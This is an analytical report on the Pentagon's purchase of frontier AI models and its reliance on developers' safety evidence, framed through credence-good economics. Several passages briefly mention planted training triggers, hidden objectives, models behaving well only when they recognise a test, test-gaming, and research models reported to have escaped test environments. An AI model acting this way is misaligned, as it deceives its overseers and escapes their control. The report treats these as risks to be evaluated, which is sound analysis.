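# The Pentagon's Reliance on AI Developers' Own Safety Evidence, and the Model Access Its Agreements Grant

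## How the Pentagon buys frontier AI models

The United States Department of Defense uses commercial AI models for work ranging from travel forms to military intelligence. It buys the right to use these models from a few private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google, xAI and, until 2026, Anthropic. The same companies run most of the tests done before a model's release and write most of the published accounts of its risks, so the Department learns about the models largely from the companies that sell them.

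GenAI.mil, the Department's chat portal for these products, had more than 2 million users in one week, according to the Pentagon's top AI officer (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Commercial models also run on classified networks, including inside the Maven Smart System, a platform the software company Palantir built for command and intelligence work.

### What the Department is buying

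A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A model that qualified two years ago usually no longer does. The frontier models the Pentagon buys are mostly large language models, which produce text, computer code or images in response to written requests. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes their output as "convincing but not always correct".

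A frontier AI model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training begins with weights that are close to random. The developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights towards values that would have predicted that text better. Further rounds of training then shape how the model responds to requests. A person can learn almost nothing by looking at the weights, but anyone with a usable copy can run the model, study its internal workings with special tools, and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI keep the weights of their best models to themselves.

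Customers usually get an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send inputs to a computer that holds the model and receive outputs. The model's weights stay on that computer. A chat window allows the same exchange without programming, but with less freedom to automate it. Many Pentagon staff have had only the chat window. In September 2026 an official complained that GenAI.mil offered no API access and no way to build agents (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps rather than only answering a question. In an example from the trade publication Breaking Defense, a chatbot can suggest a holiday itinerary, while an agent can book the hotel with the traveller's credit card.

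Developers also train their models to refuse some requests that they could fulfil. For example, the news site The Intercept found in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the consumer version of ChatGPT will not help to prioritise enemy fighters for drone strikes. A refusal that makes sense for the public can get in the way of an officer whose job is targeting, so the military has an interest in which requests the developer trains them to refuse. A contract document The Intercept obtained called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Department both deny that they agreed to that wording, and say the document was a draft.

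The last term is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer largely decides which tests to run and how much of the results to publish, but the card is still the fullest account of a model's safety that most outsiders will see.

### The office that buys, and its changing names

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the 2025 purchases. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which is Congress's research staff, traces the office to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center of 2018. A December 2021 memo replaced the center with the CDAO, which reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the Department's second-ranking official. Its duties included AI strategy, AI policy and removing barriers to AI adoption.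 In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion", while supporters said it would bring research and deployment closer together.

The office can sign contracts on its own authority and did so for the 2025 awards. It says its mission is to speed up the adoption of data, analytics and AI across the Department.

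In September 2025 President Trump issued an executive order making "Department of War" a secondary name for the Department of Defense. Only Congress can change the formal name, so official papers and news reports use both names for the Pentagon. On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, as recorded in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change followed a presidential order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and it does not reflect a technical milestone.

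### Ordinary contracts and prototype agreements

The Department commits more than $300 billion a year to goods, services and research. Most of these purchases follow procurement statutes, the government-wide Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. The two regulations supply standard clauses on matters such as competition, accounting and the government's rights in what it receives. A company that thinks an award is unfair can formally protest it.

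The CDAO instead bought frontier AI through an "other transaction", so named because the law that created it describes a transaction other than a contract, a cooperative agreement or a grant. It is still a contract in the everyday sense, since both sides sign it and it binds them. The Department confirmed in the Federal Register (2023) that an other transaction for a prototype, or prototype agreement, falls outside both rulebooks. In a 2017 provision, which GovInfo reproduces beside the main statute, Congress told the secretary of defense to establish a preference for such transactions in science, technology and prototyping programmes.

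Some conditions remain, and the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Department's buyers, lists them in its *Contracting Cone*. A project can qualify if a "non-traditional" defence contractor takes a significant part in it. Such a contractor is, roughly, a company that has not recently done defence work under the full federal cost-accounting rules. The public records for OpenAI and Anthropic both cite this ground and list the award as competed. Large commercial technology companies can therefore qualify for a route that Congress opened partly to attract firms new to defence work.

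A successful prototype can also lead to a production award without a new competition. If that award is a production contract, the ordinary procurement rules apply again. By then, though, the Department may have spent a year or two building its tools around one company's model.

For safety, the freedom to negotiate a prototype agreement matters more than its speed. In an ordinary contract, standard clauses settle many terms in advance, whether or not they suit the buyer. In a prototype agreement, officials can include, amend or omit those clauses. If the Department wants test results, training details or access to the model's internals, its negotiators must think to ask for them, and the developer must agree.

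### The awards of 2025

OpenAI's award came first, in June 2025. The Department's notice, which the contract database HigherGov reproduces in its entry *HQ08832590012*, describes a fixed-amount prototype agreement worth $200 million. OpenAI was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and for the Department's internal business. On 14 July the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with the same ceiling. The prototypes were to be new tools built with the companies' models, which were already on sale. The main tools ordered were what the CDAO called "agentic AI workflows".

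It did not name the missions, as Albon (2025) pointed out at the time in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Albon also noted that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had come under scrutiny after an update led it to produce racist and antisemitic comments and, in one instance, to refer to itself as "MechaHitler". The episode shows that a developer can change a model's behaviour with an update, so a customer's tests of one version may not apply to the next.

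A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement as it stands, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. When the Department signed with OpenAI, it obligated $1,999,998, about one per cent of the ceiling. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic, *HQ08832590014*, lists the same amount. The rest depends on options, which are further pieces of work that the CDAO may order. The $800 million reported in headlines about frontier AI was therefore the sum of four ceilings, and Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* cautioned that the CDAO might not use all its options.

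HigherGov's entry for OpenAI, last modified on 31 March 2026, still listed total obligations of about $2 million. An amendment had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar. The Department may have spent more than this on OpenAI's models, because the parties had expanded the agreement by then and a public database may not capture everything the Department pays or which contract it uses.

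Even the full ceilings are small sums for these companies. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, fifty times the maximum value of its award. The Pentagon is a prestigious customer, but in 2025 developers did not depend on its money.

The Pentagon also has ways to get frontier models besides the four agreements. When the CDAO announced them, it was already giving military commands access to commercial models through an Army workspace and through platforms with embedded models, such as Maven. In those cases, soldiers read the model's output in software made by a company other than the model's developer.

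### From the awards to December 2026

The main events since then run as follows.

- December 2025: the Department launched GenAI.mil for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model on offer.
- January 2026: the Department released a six-page AI strategy built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects", as Breaking Defense reported.
- February and March 2026: Anthropic refused on 26 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, according to the account of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).
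- May 2026: by this month the Department had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI to use their models on classified networks, OpenAI's dating from 27 February.
- September 2026: The Intercept, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that it had obtained by suing the Department.

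ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Department's standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. A CDAO timeline describes the portal's tools as "certified safe" for such information. "Safe" here refers to where the data goes and who can access it, so a model on a secure server can still confidently give an officer false information.

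Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake and said the priority was to have several. Having several models protects the Department if one supplier falls behind or stops supplying it, but does much less to reduce its reliance on developers' own safety evidence, because each additional model comes with its own developer's account of how it behaves.

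The Anthropic dispute is still in court. A federal district judge ruled for the company in August. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Department's designation, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The vote was two to one, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The full court had not yet decided when Morse (2026) reviewed the case on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

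The renamed Super Intelligence Office says its existing programmes and partnerships continue without interruption, but it has become less transparent. By late November, its website named only two officials, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven programme, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

The public can read little beyond redacted contracts and the developers' system cards. The Department can read the full contracts and use the models every day. The developers hold the weights, training records and complete test results, and under the 2025 agreements they also brief the Department on the risks of future models. This raises the questions of what each party knows about the models and whose word the Pentagon relies on when it deploys them.

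## What it means to rely on a developer's evidence

The Department relies on a developer's claim when it bases a decision on that claim without having checked it, and could not readily have checked it with the access, staff and time it had. For example, a developer might state that its model almost never invents facts when summarising long documents, and a command might then use the model to summarise intelligence reports. The command is relying on the developer if nobody in government has measured how often the model invents facts, and nobody there could have done so before the command needed the summaries.

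The words "could not readily" matter because they affect the remedy. If a command could run a test in an afternoon but hasn't, its commander can order it to, but an order will not help if the command lacks the access, the test data or the specialists.

An agency relies on a developer's claim if its decision would not stand without that claim. Otherwise, the claim is one input among several. If military testers had already run the model on several hundred of their own reports and found few errors, for example, the developer's figure would only add to their confidence. A company's system card, its sales briefing and a news story that quotes the briefing count as a single piece of evidence because they all come from the company.

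Under delegation, by contrast, the developer makes the decision. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests decides what a soldier can get from that model. If it can replace the version on a military server without asking, it also decides which model the soldier uses. When the Department only relies on the developer's evidence, an official still makes the decision and has to answer for the result, but bases that decision on facts the developer supplied.

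Officials can rely on a developer's claims without reading them. If they approve a model because they assume a well-known company must have tested it, they are also relying on the developer, with even less evidence. Some reliance is reasonable because nobody can check everything. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) says the office's assurance work aims to give commanders, taxpayers and others "justified confidence" in AI systems. A long record of accurate claims might justify some confidence in a developer without a new test, but an official would still want to know which claims the government has tested and which it has taken on trust.

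### Who checks what

Security authorization concerns the computer system that hosts a model. An official reviews the evidence on the system's security and, if the risk seems acceptable, signs an "authorization to operate". For GenAI.mil, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the hosting environment. According to a former defence official in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The government therefore produces much of this evidence itself, but neither the evidence nor the Impact Level 5 clearance covers the accuracy of the model's answers.

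The Department has sometimes blurred the line between security and accuracy. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), it reasonably wrote that certification made the tools "secure for operational use". It then wrote that Gemini's use of Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable", but gave no error rate. A search can correct a mistake about a public fact, but it helps little with a sensitive document that Google has never indexed, and the model can misread the page it finds.

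Tests of a particular use examine whether a model does one job well enough. The best public example is a pilot that CDAO ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, using red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models in two jobs, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. This evidence is valuable because the testers know the work and did not build the models. However, it covers only those models and jobs, and a count of potential faults does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

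Users also produce evidence when they try a prototype and report what they think of it. They are good at finding clumsy tools and obvious mistakes, but they cannot report errors they did not notice, and few will try what an enemy would try. Usage figures are weaker evidence still, because a tool can be convenient to use even when its output is wrong. When the Department announced its classified-network agreements in May 2026, it pointed to 1.3 million employees who had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected in a July letter to Hegseth that these numbers were the only sign of success the Department had offered.

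That leaves claims about a model's general behaviour: how often it makes things up, how easily someone can manipulate it, and whether it acts in ordinary use as it did in tests. The developer produces most of this evidence. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, for instance, it wrote that safeguards in the model and the platform "promote robustness and reliability". The phrase describes an aim and contains no measurement. A developer's full test results can be much more informative than its announcements, but the developer does not have a military unit's files or know everything the unit's enemies might try. The Department relies on developers most for claims of this kind because it is least able to check them.

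### What is public about the Pentagon's own tests

Most of what the public knows about the Department's own testing of language models dates from before the summer 2025 awards. In February 2024, Scale AI announced a one-year contract to build a testing framework for CDAO. The trade news site DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the framework would include test questions drawn from military work, such as organising the findings of after-action reports. That December, CDAO published a toolkit to go with its "Guidelines and Guardrails" memo on generative AI. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) says the toolkit added 33 tools to an earlier version, along with a screening guide to help staff judge whether generative AI suits their need. CDAO described this as support for a "federated" approach, in which project leaders across the Department assess their own systems,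 so the toolkit helps conscientious leaders but leaves the testing to them.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) fits commercial models less well because it concerns developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still building a system. A frontier model arrives already trained, so much of that stage has taken place inside the company.

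The government has compared models for itself at least once. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a classified NSA review of language models from November 2024. People familiar with the review told the Journal that the NSA found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with models such as Claude, and that this discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Under President Biden, CDAO found the developer's evidence too thin to rely on and declined to pursue Grok. Its reasons included weak guardrails, training data that was hard to trace, and too little adversarial testing by xAI of its own model.

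The same office still included xAI in its July 2025 awards. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in February 2026. His team had written memos about Grok's safety problems, and according to the Journal's sources, he left partly over concerns that safety had become an afterthought. These accounts come from unnamed people. xAI had also released newer models since the NSA's review, so officials may have had reasons to change their minds, but they have not published any.

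The public can see security accreditations and lists of uses for the models now on GenAI.mil. When the Department of War launched ChatGPT Mil in August 2026, it described the product as suited to "document-heavy" work and reported no tests of how often the product makes mistakes. In a March letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) had asked whether the Department had evaluated xAI's assurances about Grok or run any test and evaluation on the model. In the July letter, she also asked how the Department compares models for a given job and how it validates AI-generated targeting information. She wrote that the Department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its testing.

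The Department may well have run secret tests, and it has good reason to keep some of them secret, since published results could show an enemy which attacks work. But outsiders cannot tell whether a test was kept secret or never run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Department to go beyond "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations" and test models itself.

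The known staffing doesn't suggest a large hidden effort, at least in the office responsible for oversight. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Department counted 378 uses of AI that same month, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Three people can write guidance for that many projects but cannot look closely at many of them.

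Congress has ordered a more systematic approach to assessing AI models. Its annual defence policy act (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025) requires the Department to set up a team under the head of CDAO to write a standard assessment framework. The framework is due by June 2027, and assessments of all major AI systems are due by January 2028, when GenAI.mil will have been running for two years.

### The argument over vetting in 2025

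Soon after the July 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done to establish that the four companies' models could be trusted with military work. A defence official replied by email that the Department was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle", and declined to elaborate. The official also wrote that the Department would assess the models' risks in its own uses as part of the prototype work. DefenseScoop published the reply on 4 August, along with criticism from two specialists, in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

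Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official had missed an easy chance to talk about testing. For operational use, Shanahan wanted the companies' internal results combined with the government's own tests. The developer's evidence would then be one input among several, provided the government's tests covered the same claims. If the company tests whether its model resists manipulation and the government tests only whether the model writes good summaries, the Department still relies on the company's evidence about manipulation.

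Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said that military and safety-critical systems have always needed an independent assessment of the companies' claims. Khlaaf added that this work normally takes much longer than the Department had allowed. The Department had also just halved its operational testing office. Based on public test results, Khlaaf expected the models to miss the usual thresholds for critical military work.

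The Department could reasonably answer that a prototype agreement exists to find out whether something works, so full testing before signature would defeat its purpose. Khlaaf replied that experiments carry risks too. If the military trains a model further on its own data, an outsider may be able to extract that data by questioning the model. Someone may also have planted a behaviour during the original training that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Both dangers are real, but they depend on how the experiment is set up. A trial on invented data, in an isolated system, can do little harm even with an untested model.

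Five months after the awards, the Department was offering Gemini to its whole workforce for daily use, so the defence that these were only prototypes no longer held. The Department's announcement did not include any of the promised risk assessments.

OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions. An Anthropic official cited Claude models' good results on public leaderboards and an international certification, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI work and does not test particular models. The official added that Anthropic does not share its weights. Shanahan had said that having the weights would let the government do much more.

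### New models within thirty days

In his AI strategy memo to the Pentagon's leaders on 9 January 2026, Hegseth set a goal of deploying the latest models "within 30 days of public release" and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases (Department of War, 2026). He also told officials to eliminate "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding, including authorizations to operate, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement. Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts and judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

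The board still cannot waive tests that Congress requires by law, and Hegseth's memo asks CDAO for criteria for "robust experimentation". But the deadline limits what the Department can readily check. Unless a developer hands over a model before its release, government testers have at most 30 days, and in that time other staff must secure and install it. Work on the first version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil took from February to August 2026, though updates should go faster now that the environment exists. Even so, under a one-month deadline, testers must take on trust a claim that would take them three months to check.

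Critics of fast approval tend to underrate the case for it. Newer models are often more accurate and harder to manipulate, so an old model that passed a long test may be worse than a new one that passed a short test. Slow approval also doesn't stop people from using AI. Shanahan was sure in 2025 that Pentagon staff were already using commercial models against the rules, and an approved tool at least keeps their data on government systems. Some faults also appear only once many people use a product.

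The Pentagon is also competing with other militaries. Graham reported that in September its top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A military that waits years for a gain that large is at a disadvantage in the meantime.

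These are good arguments for short tests and quick updates, but they don't show that testing is an obstacle. If a new model is better, a quick test will usually confirm it. But a model that is better on average can still be worse at the one task a unit needs. The memo requires measurements of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", as well as benchmarks for political "objectivity", but it doesn't require any specific measure of errors.

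A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes a compromise. It would write the 30-day goal into law, but would also require the Department to build up adversarial testing, keep a record of each model's versions and performance, and comply with existing test rules. This seems better than the memo's arrangement, although the draft does not specify how much testing must finish before day 30.

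### One model in two jobs

The definition of reliance is easiest to understand by comparing different uses of the same model. Suppose a clerk uses a language model to draft travel orders. The model gets a date wrong, and the clerk or the traveller corrects it after checking the draft against the itinerary. At worst, someone misses a flight. To approve this use, the Department needs to know that the data will stay on its system, which the security authorization covers, and that the drafts save time, which a short trial can show. The approval does not depend on any published claim about the model's general behaviour.

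Now suppose an intelligence unit gives the same model several thousand reports and asks it to nominate possible targets. An officer reviews the list and, given time, can compare each nominated site with imagery. But the officer will not see the sites the model left out, and an invented detail in a summary can look exactly like a real one. Approval now depends on how often the model invents details and whether an enemy could mislead it with planted reports. If the Department hasn't tested the model on this job, it is relying on the developer's evidence for both.

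An officer's approval is a real check on such systems only if the officer has enough time and information to say no. Defenders of the systems point out that a person makes the final choice, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always decide what to shoot. He also wrote that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds, but people used part of that time to examine the evidence.

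A model used for both travel orders and targeting has the same weights, system card and, possibly, security authorization in each job. Approval for travel orders should not carry over to targeting. In practice, models do move between kinds of work. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat, yet the Department lists planning among the uses of ChatGPT Mil. The military has already gone further on classified systems, where Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

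Congress has started to tie the assessment of AI to how it will be used. Section 1533 requires the new team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use. The House draft would also have the Department update its weapons policy to cover AI that influences decisions about force, including target development, with testing in proportion to the risk.

### Does office work need special checks?

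If the travel orders need so little evidence, perhaps all office uses do. When the Department buys a word processor, it checks that the software is secure and then lets staff use it, without testing the quality of what they write with it. On this view, a chatbot that drafts memos deserves the same treatment, and heavier checks would waste scarce testers on trivial risks while staff went back to unapproved tools.

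The argument is right about a lot of daily work, but it treats language models too much like ordinary software. A spreadsheet adds a column the same way every time, and if the formula is wrong, someone can find the mistake and fix it for good. A language model can summarise nine reports correctly and invent a fact in the tenth. Rare errors add up over tens of millions of prompts. If one answer in 10,000 contained a serious mistake that nobody caught, ten million prompts would produce a thousand of them.

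Office work also feeds into other decisions. Khlaaf warned that small errors in routine tasks can build up and reach intelligence or command decisions. Some office documents are important in themselves, such as the reports to Congress that lawmakers use to oversee the Department. Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to write such reports, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

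Under section 1533, an AI system that handles human resources or administration can count as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year and materially affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily has enough users. Whether it meets the rest of the definition depends on the systems it connects to, and agents are likely to connect it to more.

It is better to divide uses by whether the person using the output can tell when it is wrong than by whether the work is office or combat. A logistics officer who asks for a draft on a familiar subject will catch most mistakes, so the Department needs little from the developer beyond a secure product. A commander who reads a summary because there is no time to read the original can't catch the summary's mistakes, even if it came from the same chat window. Before encouraging such use, the Department should at least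 test the model's summaries against a sample of its own documents. That test doesn't require the weights or the developer's permission, and it could be done within thirty days.

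## Why a buyer cannot judge a model's safety by using it

The Department could measure within a month how often a model's summaries misstate the Department's documents. A year of daily use would not settle other safety questions, such as whether the model would behave differently in a war or whether someone planted a trigger in its training data, because users may never see any sign of either. The developer may not know the answers, but it knows much more than the buyer because it trained the model and has the full test results. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry and have studied its effects on markets since 1970.

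### When the seller knows more

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as its example. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a car with hidden faults. A buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so the cars on sale are worse than average.

Akerlof showed that this can stop trade entirely. To put his example in dollars, suppose cars are worth between nothing and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of $10,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, who won't pay $10,000 for them. If the price drops to $7,500, owners whose cars are worth more than that to them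 withdraw too. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three-quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody buys one. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away, as well as the money cheated buyers lose.

The market for frontier models has not collapsed, because buyers can see that the models are capable and will pay for that. A milder distortion is more likely, in which developers compete less on the qualities buyers can't see than on those they can. In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) model this mathematically with two firms that each choose between a cheap, fast AI system and one that makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more. A firm with the reliable system can buy a truthful certificate, but only some customers understand it. On average, customers then value the reliable system's advantage at λv −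 ℓ, where v is the benefit of fewer errors, λ is the share of customers who understand the certificate, and ℓ is the value they lose to the extra delay.

Suppose v is 10 and ℓ is 3. If half the customers understand the certificate, the reliable system seems better by 2. If only a fifth do, it seems worse by 1, although anyone who used it would be better off by 7, before subtracting the price. Under some conditions both firms sell the unreliable system, even though society would gain if one of them switched.

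The Pentagon has an advantage over ordinary customers because one competent office could review a developer's safety evidence on behalf of 2 million users. But the responsible AI office was badly understaffed in early 2026.

### Search, experience and credence

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. In 1973, Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* added the credence good, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using it.

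Repairs are the usual example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing. A wisdom tooth can also ache even though it was healthy at the last check-up, so neither a good outcome nor a bad one proves whether the expert was honest.

Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, 2011). In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can tell whether it worked, like a driver whose car starts again after a repair. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, like a shopper who wants tuna caught without harm to dolphins. Model safety is closer to the second, because the Department knows it wants a model that doesn't invent targets but has difficulty telling whether it has one.

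A language model has some attributes of each kind. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of economic research on how buyers inform themselves, favours applying "search" and "experience" to a product's attributes instead of to the whole product. A frontier model's attributes can be classified roughly as follows.

| Property | How the Department could judge it | Class |
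|---|---|---|
| Price, speed, fluency | A demonstration | Search |
| Usefulness in routine work, needless refusals | A few weeks of use | Experience |
| Errors in summaries | Comparing a sample with the originals | Search or experience if someone checks, otherwise credence |
| Resistance to an enemy's manipulation | Attacks by skilled testers, with no guarantee that they try what the enemy will | Mostly credence |
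| Hidden objectives or planted triggers | Perhaps nothing in ordinary use | Credence |
| Behaviour in a major war | Exercises, which give partial evidence | Credence in peacetime |

How much a buyer can learn by using a model depends partly on effort. A unit that compares 300 summaries with the original reports can estimate the error rate itself rather than take it on trust. Effort helps less with a hidden objective, an aim that a model picked up in training and does not reveal, because such a model might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Wartime conditions are also hard to sample, because nobody can collect in advance the false reports that an enemy will plant in the next war.

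### The argument that safety is a credence good

The argument has three premises:

1. A buyer learns about safety from use only if an unsafe model fails visibly more often than a safe one.
2. The failures that matter most are rare, or need conditions that ordinary work doesn't produce.
3. When such a failure happens, the buyer often can't recognise it or trace it to the model.

If all three are true, an unsafe model is almost as likely as a safe one to go months without visible trouble, so the buyer learns little from such a period.

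The first premise is close to a definition. The second can be shown with arithmetic. If a model invents a target once in every 100,000 summaries, a unit that reads 10,000 of them has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing an invented target. The third premise has some experimental support. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people struggled to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it. Explanations from the algorithm could make the problem worse.

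However, failures do surface over time. People learned that Grok had produced antisemitic comments without seeing xAI's test results. The Department also has far more users than any single unit. If 2 million people sent five prompts each, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 prompts would appear about 100 times, and somebody would probably report it. On this view, safety is an experience good, but judging it takes many users.

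That answer works well for faults that ordinary users meet and notice, but poorly for faults that appear only under attack or in a crisis, because more peacetime prompts don't bring them out. A unit that finds a failure on a classified network can warn few people, and the developer may never hear of it. Failures can also be hard to trace to the model. If a strike hits the wrong building, the cause could be an old map, a lying informant, a tired officer or a model's summary, and investigators may not think to check the summary. Under the 30-day goal for new models, the Department may also have replaced the version that failed before anyone works out what happened.

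Even serious failures can stay hidden from outsiders. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* in August 2026, Holz noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models broke out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credited the companies for reporting this, but added that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify the events.

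A model is therefore a credence good only in some respects. A clerk can judge most of what he or she needs from a model by using it, but most of the properties that matter for targeting don't show up in use, so the Department has to rely on someone's report for those.

### How much a favourable report is worth

Suppose a buyer thinks a model is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and a safe model gets a favourable report 95 per cent of the time. How much a favourable report should reassure the buyer depends on how often an unsafe model would also get one, and the report may not include that rate.

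Suppose 80 out of 100 such models are safe, and 76 of those 80 get a favourable report. If the tests are strict and an unsafe model passes 30 per cent of the time, 6 of the 20 unsafe models also get a favourable report. Then 76 of the 82 models with favourable reports are safe, so a favourable report raises the buyer's estimate that a model is safe from 80 per cent to about 93 per cent. If the tests are lax and an unsafe model passes 90 per cent of the time, 18 unsafe models get a favourable report. Then 76 of 94 are safe, and the buyer's estimate rises only to about 81 per cent.

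In general, if q is the chance that an unsafe model gets a favourable report, the buyer's confidence after seeing one should be

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × q).

The figures are invented, and real models aren't simply safe or unsafe, but the formula shows that even an honest report provides almost no evidence of safety if unsafe models pass the same tests. A buyer who can't estimate q therefore can't say how strong the report's evidence is. One who thinks q is equally likely to be 30 or 90 per cent should put the probability that the model is safe at about 86 per cent.

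An unfavourable report is also more informative when the tests are strict. It cuts the buyer's confidence to 22 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when the tests are lax. Trouble-free use can be treated as evidence in the same way as a report. The unit that read 10,000 summaries without finding an invented target should raise its confidence from 80 per cent to about 82, because an unsafe model would usually have given the same result.

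Several things raise q. Testers may have too little time or may not think of the danger that matters. A developer may publish only its better results. A model may also game the test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes both this problem and short testing windows.

In theory, buyers can handle selective publication by assuming the worst about anything a seller leaves out. If disclosure is free and buyers can verify it, the best sellers will disclose, then the next best will, to avoid being taken for worse, and so on. Erlei and colleagues note that this often fails in practice because sellers make bad news hard to find or the facts hard to follow.

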